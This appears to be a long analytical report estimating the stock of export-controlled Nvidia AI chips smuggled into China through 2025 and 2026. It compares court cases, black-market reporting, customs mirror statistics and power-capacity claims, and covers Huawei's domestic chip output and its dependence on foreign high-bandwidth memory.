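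Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Alibaba says its subsidiary never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

Internal Megaspeed records obtained by Reuters list $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware in 2024 and 2025. Converting this total into a number of chips would be misleading because, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, it includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals. Bloomberg valued Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion or more, which is about $34,000 per chip. At that price, $13.3 billion would buy about 390,000 chips, nearly three times the number Megaspeed is known to have imported. At least $3.6 billion of the total relates to computing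 capacity that Alibaba's subsidiary arranged to use outside China. Reuters found no evidence in the records that hardware had reached China.

*Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that The New York Times traced nearly 400 restricted servers to three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui with links to Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. At eight chips each, the servers would contain about 3,200 chips. Even if all of them came from Megaspeed, they would account for only 6 per cent of the missing 50,000. Nvidia says that it followed the rules.

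EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) gave a much larger number in November 2026, reporting that a network of companies linked to Huang had supplied 240,000 chips to Chinese customers. The report is third-hand, as the Korean broadcaster YTN cited Reuters, which had drawn on The Information. The total includes chips that Chinese companies rented in data centres abroad as well as chips they received directly, and the report does not establish how many entered China.

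The 240,000 chips probably overlap with Megaspeed's imports, since the network included a Megaspeed subsidiary. If they include all 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported, then at least 86,000 of the 240,000 were still at its sites when Nvidia took its inventory, and at most 154,000 could have gone to China. EconoTimes reports that Singapore closed an investigation into Megaspeed for lack of evidence. Adding the 240,000 to Epoch AI's cases would count many of the same chips twice and include others that never left Southeast Asia.

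### Scaling up for undetected smuggling

Epoch AI reduces the alleged total of 282,000 H100e because some allegations may be false or overstated, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling.

In round numbers, three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all of the chips in the smaller cases add up to about 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate overall, which lowers the total to 153,000.

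The increase depends on the detection rate, the share of all diverted computing power that authorities or journalists have discovered:

total diverted = detected amount ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI's median detection rate is 24.5 per cent, and dividing 153,000 by 0.245 gives about 620,000 H100e. The simulation's median is lower, at 530,000, which corresponds to about 130,000 detected at the same rate. The simulation's inputs evidently tend to fall below the midpoints used here.

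Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI based its estimate partly on research into other crimes. Investigators detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier shipments. It estimates a detection rate of 10 to 80 per cent in its main text, but 10 to 60 per cent in a note.

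| Detection rate | Total if every alleged chip reached China | Total after discounting the allegations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.3 million H100e |
| 24.5% | 1.15 million H100e | 530,000 H100e |
| 80% | 350,000 H100e | 160,000 H100e |

The resale estimate reduces these swings in the final total. If the resale estimate stayed at Epoch AI's median of 700,000 H100e and both estimates had equal weight, the combined total would be roughly 1 million at a detection rate of 10 per cent and 430,000 at 80 per cent.

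Dividing by a detection rate also magnifies the effect of each new case. Without the Supermicro indictment, the same method and detection rate would have given a diversion estimate less than half as large. Because the indictment revealed smuggling that had already happened, it is a reason to raise the detection rate as well as the detected amount. An analyst who raised only the detected amount would add about four H100e to the estimate for every one that prosecutors discovered.

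More cases may follow. BIS put a hold on shipments to the front company in the Supermicro case long before the charges became public, so other investigations could be under way.

### Epoch AI's estimate from the black market

Selling controlled chips isn't illegal within China, so sellers advertise and journalists can find them. Epoch AI used this reporting for its resale estimate, which follows the CNAS method of multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each one sells. It kept the CNAS range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 but widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting on the number of sellers.

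Epoch AI also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the H20 ban gave Chinese companies more reason to buy smuggled chips. The Financial Times reported that sellers moved more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in those months. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* says that one company in Anhui and its affiliates sold nearly $400 million worth of B200 racks from mid-May, at $489,000 each. That is about 820 racks, or 6,500 chips if each rack held eight. Selling that many in about two months is a rate of nearly 40,000 chips a year, which matches the high-end figure Epoch AI used for sellers during the ban.

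Epoch AI changed how the simulation handles the volume per seller. Grunewald and Fist drew one average volume in each round and applied it to every seller, so the whole market was either large or small. Drawing a separate volume for each seller would instead greatly understate the uncertainty in the total, because high and low draws would mostly cancel out. Epoch AI chose a compromise in which all sellers have good and bad years together, but their individual volumes still differ.

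Some buyers arrange their own smuggling rather than using sellers whom journalists could find. Epoch AI assumes that sellers handle about 82% of smuggled chips (90% interval: 57–96%), so it divides the market total by that share, which adds about 22% at the median. This gives a resale estimate of 700,000 H100e (90% interval: 230,000–2.3 million).

The resale estimate is a useful check on the diversion estimate, but its agreement with the other two models is weaker evidence because all three totals depend partly on a newspaper's count of about 70 distributors in mid-2024. ChinaTalk used the CNAS result for 2024, and Epoch AI used the CNAS range for sellers. None of the models draws on customs discrepancies or electricity use, which would provide more independent evidence.

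### Why combining the estimates raises the median

In each round of the simulation, Epoch AI averaged one diversion total and one resale total, giving somewhat more weight to diversion because indictments often include specific quantities. The median of these averages was about 660,000 H100e. That is higher than 615,000, the midpoint between the diversion median (530,000) and the resale median (700,000), even though the extra weight on diversion should pull the result down.

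Averaging has this effect because, in both distributions, the high values are further from the median than the low values are. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 200,000, 500,000 or 1.1 million H100e, so that both medians are 500,000. Taking one value from each gives nine equally likely pairs, whose averages, in thousands, are 200, 350, 350, 500, 650, 650, 800, 800 and 1,100. The median of these averages is 650,000, although there is no new evidence.

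Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval. Each estimate is 200,000 in a third of the rounds, but their average is that low only when both are, which happens in one round out of nine. The same is true of the highest value.

The narrower interval is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Epoch AI could instead have picked one of the two estimates at random in each round, to reflect doubt about which method is right. If both estimates are lognormal and equally likely to be picked, the median would be about 610,000 H100e and the 90% interval about 200,000 to 1.9 million. The choice of how to combine the estimates adds about 50,000 H100e to the median, which is small compared with the uncertainty about detection.

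### Yearly figures

| Period | Model | Chips (90% interval) | H100e (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
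| Total through 2025 | ChinaTalk | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1,345,000) |
| Total through 2025 | Epoch AI | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

According to Epoch AI's median estimates, the number of smuggled chips grew by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their computing power tripled. Computing power grew faster because Blackwell chips such as the B200, which hardly existed in 2024, made up about half of the smuggled chips in 2025. Smuggling also became China's main source of new foreign computing power. China legally bought about half a million H20s in 2025, equal to about 75,000 H100e, and smuggling added more than six times as much computing power.

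The assumed mix of chip models also explains much of the gap between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates for 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is 30 per cent higher in chips but 54 per cent higher in H100e, because it assumes a larger share of Blackwell chips. Some evidence supports that assumption. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most popular and widely available chip on the black market, and the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites seem to be mostly Blackwells.

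### The estimate of 25,000 chips and Nvidia's denials

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centres in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. Two former senior Biden administration officials told Bloomberg that China had only about 25,000 restricted chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. This was not an official count, and BIS did not respond when Bloomberg asked for a figure.

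Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that people familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg they doubted that any organised network could supply more than 100,000 restricted chips. Bloomberg found no evidence that China had obtained, or could obtain, the 115,000 chips the plans would require.

The two officials may have had access to intelligence that outside researchers lack. However, they had left the government by January 2025, so their estimate may describe the stock around the end of 2024. A figure of 25,000 is within the CNAS interval for that year but far below the 66,000 lower bound of Epoch AI's interval.

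Public allegations from that period add up to 24,800 chips, almost the same number. Journalists had reported deals for about 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Epoch AI also lists alleged diversions of about 10,000 and 5,600 H100s, together worth $390 million. A fraud case that Singapore brought against three people in early 2025 involved the same amount, so these are probably the same chips. If China really had only 25,000, either the public had already heard about nearly all of the smuggling or some of these allegations are wrong. The officials may also have counted only the chips they could confirm.

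The investigators' doubts about large networks are weak evidence, because the US government had few people looking for them. Grunewald and Fist note that BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in two months of spring 2025, which suggests that investigators in mid-2025 could have underestimated the scale of smuggling.

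Nvidia has consistently played down smuggling. Asia Business Daily reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. A few weeks later, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said smuggling was happening. Tom's Hardware reports in *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* that Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" when the restricted chips turned up there.

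Nvidia's main argument is that data centres are "massive and complex systems, making smuggling extremely difficult", as it told Bloomberg in a statement quoted in TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*. It told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled products is "a losing proposition", since Nvidia services and supports only authorised products. The lack of support makes smuggled chips less useful, but it is weak evidence that few of them arrive. The Anhui company was selling complete racks that customers could use immediately, which would remove some of the difficulty.

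Smuggling may well be a small part of Nvidia's business. In Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips provide only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but nearly three-fifths of the computing power in China's stock of controlled foreign chips.

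## Smuggled chips estimated from trade records and power capacity

Trade records suggest that large-scale smuggling continued in 2026. In that year's public customs data, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, found at least $11 billion of shipments that they believe were mostly AI servers bound for China. That would pay for about 220,000 chips, or about 550,000 H100e if all were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

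Their firm, the semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis, also says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That could mean 750,000 chips or 1.5 million, depending on how much power each chip accounts for. Neither the trade-record estimate nor the power estimate relies on the newspaper count of distributors used in the black-market estimates. But customs categories don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, and SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its power figure to clients, so outsiders can't check it.

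### Mirror statistics

When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import. Economists call these paired records mirror statistics. They should roughly match, so a large gap can mean that someone hid shipments from one of the governments.

Exporters of AI chips have much more reason to hide a shipment than buyers in China do, because trading the chips isn't illegal there. US rules require an export licence, and Malaysia has required its own permit for high-performance American chips since 2025. A server can therefore leave Malaysia under a false description and arrive in China under the correct one.

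Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian officers seized 30 servers at the country's main airport in October 2026. The shipper had declared them as electric components and planned to send them on to another Asian country, which the officials did not name. If such servers reached China and the importer declared them correctly, they would appear in China's server imports but not in Malaysia's server exports.

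Gaps between import and export records can also arise without smuggling. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values don't, and a server that leaves in December may not arrive until January. These effects are small for goods as expensive as AI servers. A much larger effect arises because China records the country where the goods were made, while the exporting country records where they are going next.

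Suppose a Taiwanese factory sells a $10,000 server to a distributor in Singapore, who lawfully resells it to a Chinese company. Taiwan records a $10,000 export to Singapore, and China records a $10,000 import from Taiwan. Taiwan's figures show no export to China, even though everyone reported the trade honestly.

Mirror statistics can also miss smuggling. If the importer repeats the exporter's false description, the two records match and no gap appears.

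### The gap between Malaysia and China

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by Juniewicz in September 2026, applied this method to 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those years, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz also wrote Epoch AI's estimate based on court cases and black-market reporting. Epoch AI has since used customs records to estimate each country's share of the world's AI computing power, according to its *Geopolitics of AI*.

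The gap is $3.2 billion, which Juniewicz calls consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Attributing nearly the whole gap to AI hardware is a strong assumption, because the international customs heading for computers covers everything from laptops to AI servers. Price is the usual way to tell them apart, since a server with eight leading AI chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and most ordinary servers cost a small fraction of that.

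China records imports by country of origin, which makes the Malaysian gap harder to interpret. If smugglers sent a Taiwanese server through Malaysia, China should have listed it as Taiwanese. It would count as Malaysian only if a factory in Malaysia assembled it or the importer gave the wrong origin. Lawful trade could also explain the gap, since Malaysian factories may have sold ordinary servers to distributors in Singapore or Hong Kong, who resold them to China.

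If the whole gap consists of AI servers, it represents about 64,000 chips at $400,000 per eight-chip server, or 85,000 at $300,000, which is closer to the price of the older Hopper models. That is 14 to 18 per cent of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025. Adding the two figures could count some servers twice, because prosecutors and journalists may already have found some of the servers in the gap. If Epoch's case-based estimate is right, large numbers of chips must also have reached China by routes other than Malaysia.

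Malaysia received enough hardware to supply this trade. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems there in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. That one month's shipments were worth more than half of the two-year gap. But Malaysia was attracting new data centres, so most of this equipment could have stayed in the country even if the $3 billion estimate is right.

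### The Taiwan gap and the $11 billion

The mismatch between Taiwan's and China's trade records looks much larger. Nanos and colleagues report that the value of servers China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China. They attribute this to China recording servers by where they were made, even when they arrive through other countries.

The ratio alone is weak evidence of smuggling, because every Taiwanese server that reaches China through another country increases it, whether or not the trade is legal. It also depends heavily on how little Taiwan ships directly. If Taiwan reported $100 million of direct exports and another $7.4 billion of servers arrived through other countries, the ratio would be 75 even if all of them were ordinary servers.

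The price per unit is better evidence. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of the Indonesian and Malaysian shipments by the number of units and got an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers cost. The average jumped in 2026 and is now higher than for servers going to the United States, which is building more AI data centres than any other country.

Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that the customs category still includes ordinary servers, but at these prices ordinary servers can account for very little of the total value. Suppose an AI server costs $489,000, the black-market price that the Financial Times reported for eight B200s, and an ordinary server costs $10,000. For the average price to be $400,000, about 19 per cent of the units would have to be ordinary servers, and they would make up less than 1 per cent of the total value.

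This reasoning applies only to shipments with such high average prices. Nanos and colleagues say that many of the shipments in their $11 billion total were direct imports into China at prices typical of AI servers. They don't say that all were, so some may have gone somewhere else first or had lower prices.

### Converting $11 billion into chips

At $400,000 per server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers. With eight chips in each, that makes 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip. This total, from one set of customs records, would exceed Epoch AI's median estimate of 480,000 H100e for all smuggling in 2025.

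The result depends first on the assumed price per server. Malaysia's seizures provide a check independent of the smuggling models, but they imply different prices. The 30 servers that officers found in October 2026 were worth about $407,000 each, almost exactly the assumed price. The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* describes an earlier seizure, in June, of 72 servers worth $12.93 million, or about $180,000 each.

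| Source of the price | Price per chip | Chips for $11 billion | H100e if all are Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian seizure, June 2026, assuming eight chips per server | $22,500 | 489,000 | 1.22 million |
| $400,000 per eight-chip server | $50,000 | 220,000 | 550,000 |
| Black-market B200 servers, 2025 | $61,000 | 180,000 | 450,000 |
| Blackwell chips for ByteDance in Malaysia | $70,000 | 157,000 | 393,000 |

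The last price comes from a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use would cost more than $2.5 billion. That figure may include equipment other than servers. The first row is the least plausible because a $180,000 server probably holds older or fewer chips, so multiplying by 2.5 would greatly overstate its computing power.

The number of chips per unit is also uncertain. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, built from trays that hold four each. If exporters declared each tray as a unit and the average price was still $400,000, the $11 billion would cover only 110,000 chips.

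Adding up several countries' records can also count a server twice, for example if it went from Malaysia to Indonesia before reaching China. Some AI servers could also have entered China legally in 2026, when the United States was considering licences for the H200, and those would count toward the stock as legal imports.

The $11 billion figure also underestimates total smuggling because of other omissions. It comes from an article published on 4 December 2026, so it can't cover the full year. Nanos and colleagues also believe that re-export from the United States is China's largest source of chips, but only subscribers can see most of their evidence.

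An estimate of 150,000 to 250,000 chips seems reasonable for the $11 billion, if nearly all the shipments reached mainland China. Whether they did is harder to check than the price.

### The claim of 1.5 gigawatts

SemiAnalysis first published its power figure in November 2026, when *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported that the firm's data showed more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. The figure excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules, such as the H20, so it is comparable to estimates of smuggled chips rather than of the whole controlled stock.

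SemiAnalysis evidently produced the gigawatt figure by counting chips and converting the total to power, a common measure of data centre size. It did not measure electricity use at Chinese data centres. Its Accelerator Model database tracks where manufacturers make AI chips and where the chips end up. The firm has not published the number of watts it assumed per chip, so readers cannot easily convert the gigawatts back into chips.

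Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the figure to as many as 1.5 million chips, which implies 1,000 watts each, about what a B200 draws by itself. But data centre capacity normally also includes the rest of the server, the networking and the cooling. Nvidia rates its eight-chip B200 server at up to about 14.3 kilowatts, or 1,800 watts per chip, and cooling the building takes more. Assuming 2,000 watts per chip would halve the estimate.

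| What the power covers | Watts per chip | Chips | H100e at Epoch AI's mix of models through 2025 | H100e if all are Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chip alone | 1,000 | 1.5 million | 2.1 million | 3.8 million |
| The chip and its share of the data centre | 2,000 | 750,000 | 1.1 million | 1.9 million |

Only one of these four totals falls within the case-based range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, but that range stops at the end of 2025, while Patel and colleagues give no dates and were writing near the end of 2026. Both figures are meant to describe hardware inside China. Epoch AI counts only chips smuggled into the country, and SemiAnalysis separately discusses the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

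Adding the 2026 customs figure to Epoch AI's median makes the comparison fairer and gives about 686,000 chips, or 1.2 million H100e, close to the total at 2,000 watts. The agreement is encouraging, but SemiAnalysis produced both the power figure and the $11 billion figure, so the two could share errors.

The higher estimate of 1.5 million chips is much harder to believe. If smugglers had brought in 466,000 by the end of 2025, they would have needed about a million more in 2026 to reach it. At $50,000 each, those would have cost about $52 billion, nearly five times what SemiAnalysis found in public trade records. American re-exports would have to account for most of the difference.

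SemiAnalysis has not published its method for estimating the 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues say the firm has consistently seen more chips leave the countries that make them than it can find in data centres outside China. If it assigned the missing chips to China, the figure would be very sensitive to small errors in the count outside China. The world had roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so overlooking 5 per cent of them, because they were in warehouses or unreported data centres, would add a million H100e to China's apparent total.

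The firm, whose clients pay for detailed tracking of the supply chain, may have good private evidence that rules this out. But without the data, other researchers can't tell how much of the 1.5 gigawatts the firm traced to China and how much it inferred.

### Shipment records and purchase contracts

A slower approach is to search individual documents for the chips by name. C4ADS, a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, searched trade data from Southeast Asia and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026). The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia and were worth about $13.4 million in total.

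The average shipment was worth $268,000, less than the price of one new AI server. At $30,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain about 450 chips, or roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025.

Both can be true because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned. Its search would miss servers declared as electric components and shipments through countries whose records it did not have. If C4ADS identified the shipments correctly, the true number of smuggled chips should be at least as high as its count. The number in mainland China could be lower than the count, however, since some of the chips may have stayed in Hong Kong.

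It is impossible to tell from the records how far the true total exceeds this minimum. Scaling up from the 50 shipments would require knowing what share of smugglers name the chips on their paperwork, and careful smugglers presumably don't.

AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used the same kind of data and found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. Some of these shipments may be among the 50 that C4ADS found, so adding the two counts could count them twice.

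C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* covers purchase contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. Many of the chips were part of large orders for other equipment, which makes them hard to find in the contracts.

A contract that names a chip's buyer doesn't show when the chip entered China. For example, the reseller that sold four A100s to one state-owned institute may have had them in stock since before the controls or bought them second-hand. Adding such purchases to a count of smuggled chips could count some legal sales twice.

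### Blackwell traces in Chinese models

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presented technical evidence that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell in China. The evidence comes from six models that these four Chinese developers have released since April 2026.

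Before training a model, a developer fills it with random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. The chip divides this work among its processor cores, so the same seed can produce a different arrangement of numbers if the core count changes. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 148 cores, while the versions in its GB200 and GB300 systems have 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals, and Unemployment Labs searched for the combination of seed and core layout that best matched these traces.

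The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, enough for some to match by accident. Unemployment Labs expected the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

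This is strong evidence that the developers had access to Blackwell chips, but it doesn't show where the chips were. The developers could have rented them in Malaysia, for example. The traces also identify only the hardware that generated the initial numbers. A developer could switch to different chips for the training, though that would be odd.

Some reports place hardware inside China, which the models do not. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes a GB300 NVL72 rack at a Chinese data centre linked to Huang, the former chief executive of Megaspeed. One rack contains 72 chips, or about 180 H100e. The report confirms that some of Nvidia's most powerful hardware has entered the country, but it doesn't connect that hardware to any of the six models.

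Unemployment Labs estimates that each training run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. Its best estimates for five of the models total 6,600 to 9,250 chips. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2025 implies about 55,000 smuggled Blackwells if they made up half of the total, which is several times as many as the five models would have needed. The 36,000 chips planned for ByteDance in Malaysia would also be more than enough for these runs, so the existence of the models is consistent with heavy smuggling, light smuggling or none.

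## Chinese-made chips and the foreign parts they depend on

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies had made about 2.4 million AI chips, with the combined computing power of about 904,000 H100s. The controlled stock consists of foreign processors, so it excludes these chips. They still matter to the count because published totals for China usually include them, and because most of their computing power comes from Huawei chips that relied heavily on foreign parts. The United States now restricts exports of those parts to China.

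Output is rising quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, worth about 880,000 H100e, which would nearly double the domestic stock in a year. Whether Huawei can keep up that pace depends mainly on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it can get, because its reserve of foreign memory is running out.

### The domestic stock at the end of 2025

ChinaTalk counted the chips of ten Chinese makers.

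| Maker | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend 910C) | 650,000 | 498,971 | 0.77 |
| Huawei (Ascend 910B) | 600,000 | 201,798 | 0.34 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,030 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,560 | 0.17 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |
| Five smaller makers | 195,000 | 36,729 | 0.19 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | 904,388 | 0.37 |

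Huawei made about half of the chips, but its chips provide 77 per cent of the computing power. The counts for several of the smaller makers stop in mid-2025, so the total is slightly too low, though doubling the output of all five would add only 4 per cent.

The 90% interval is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, which extends much further below the central figure than above it. ChinaTalk attributes the width mostly to uncertainty about how many H100s each chip is equivalent to, especially for Huawei's chips, and only partly to uncertainty about the number of chips.

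### How dies and memory limit output

An AI chip package contains one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of HBM. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* lists the parts of each stack as the memory dies, a base die that routes signals in and out, and the packaging that binds them together. A factory then mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense wiring.

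Huawei's Ascend 910C needs two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Some packages fail during assembly, and the parts in them are lost. The number of finished chips is therefore:

finished 910Cs = the smaller of (logic dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8) × packaging yield

Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80 per cent, meaning that 80 per cent of packages work. At that yield, Huawei could finish 400,000 chips with 2 million dies and 4 million stacks. The supply of stacks limits that total, so another million stacks would add 100,000 chips without any more dies.

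The older 910B has one die and four stacks, so it uses the parts in the same proportion. Die counts are easy to confuse with chip counts, however. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes plans for about 600,000 units of the 910C in 2026 and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. If every chip had two dies, 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 chips.

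### The dies from TSMC

US rules bar TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, from making advanced AI chips for Huawei. Huawei got around the rules by ordering through other companies. According to Epoch AI, it used a Chinese shell company called Sophgo to buy about $500 million worth of silicon wafers from TSMC in 2024. The dies were nominally Sophgo's, but reverse engineering showed that they matched those in Huawei's 910B. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that TSMC had stopped the shipments, reported the matter to the authorities and maintained that it complied with all regulations.

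SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the total number of TSMC-made dies at more than 2.9 million. ChinaTalk's count of Huawei chips through 2025 implies that they contain 1.9 million working dies, and that making them took about 2.4 million dies after allowing for packaging losses. TSMC's dies alone could therefore have supplied every Ascend in the domestic stock, with about half a million left over.

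McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, raises the possibility that TSMC made nearly all of the 910C dies. The main evidence is that the Ascend 950, which Huawei planned for 2026, has a lower total processing performance than its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei would have little reason to release a weaker chip if it had already been making 910C dies in China. Epoch AI offers the compatible explanation that Huawei shrank each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't make large dies without too many defects.

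Patel and colleagues disagree about SMIC's contribution. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, and thought that less than a tenth of its advanced capacity could produce over a million dies. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory, but teardowns cover only a few samples. The dispute has little effect on estimates of finished chips, because in both accounts Huawei had more dies than it had memory for.

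### The reserve of foreign memory

The United States announced restrictions on exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. News reports had predicted the move for months. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks in all, 7 million of them between the announcement and enforcement. Other suppliers and routes brought China's reserve to about 13 million stacks.

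Dividing 13 million by eight gives their figure of 1.6 million 910Cs. That assumes no losses and that Huawei got all the memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent, or 10.4 million stacks, and subtracts what its production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used:

| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share of the reserve | 10.4 million |
| 300,000 910Bs at four stacks each | −1.2 million |
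| 610,000 910Cs at eight stacks each | −4.9 million |
| Stacks lost in packaging | −1.5 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

After further packaging losses, 2.8 million memory stacks are enough for 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks smuggled memory replaced some of the reserve in 2025.

How many stacks Huawei has left depends on which chips used memory from the reserve. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all of these used memory from the 13 million stacks, Huawei would have had enough left for at most about 60,000 910Cs. That fits their forecast that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's larger estimate of what remains is plausible if Huawei built most of its 2024 chips before the rush of shipments at the end of that year. Nobody outside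 the company knows how many stacks it still has.

### Smuggled memory

Some foreign HBM has still reached China despite the ban. Chinese chipmakers increasingly rely on grey-market memory, at several times the price buyers pay elsewhere, according to a September 2026 Reuters report carried by WDEZ.

*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes one route, based on reporting by The Information. US rules restrict HBM sold by itself, but whether they restrict a finished package depends on its processor. A smuggler therefore has a packaging firm outside China attach Samsung or SK Hynix memory to a processor too weak for data centre use. The packages go to Hong Kong, and couriers carry them into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops there melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks crack or warp in the process. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply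 with export rules.

This trade adds only to the count of Chinese-made chips, not to the count of smuggled AI chips, because the processors fall below the control thresholds and never reach a data centre.

No one has published the volume of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates it from the financial accounts of two Samsung distributors that allegedly sold restricted HBM there. It treats their unusually high revenue as coming from smuggling and converts that revenue into memory at $15 per gigabyte, but calls the result highly speculative. At that price, a 24-gigabyte stack would cost $360. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, used to cost several hundred dollars in China but now costs about $4,000. If the distributors' prices rose to a similar level, the same revenue would represent less than a tenth as much memory.

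### Huawei's production in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, almost exactly the number Patel and colleagues forecast. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, which it calculates from the memory available for each Ascend model.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
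| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM acquired by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
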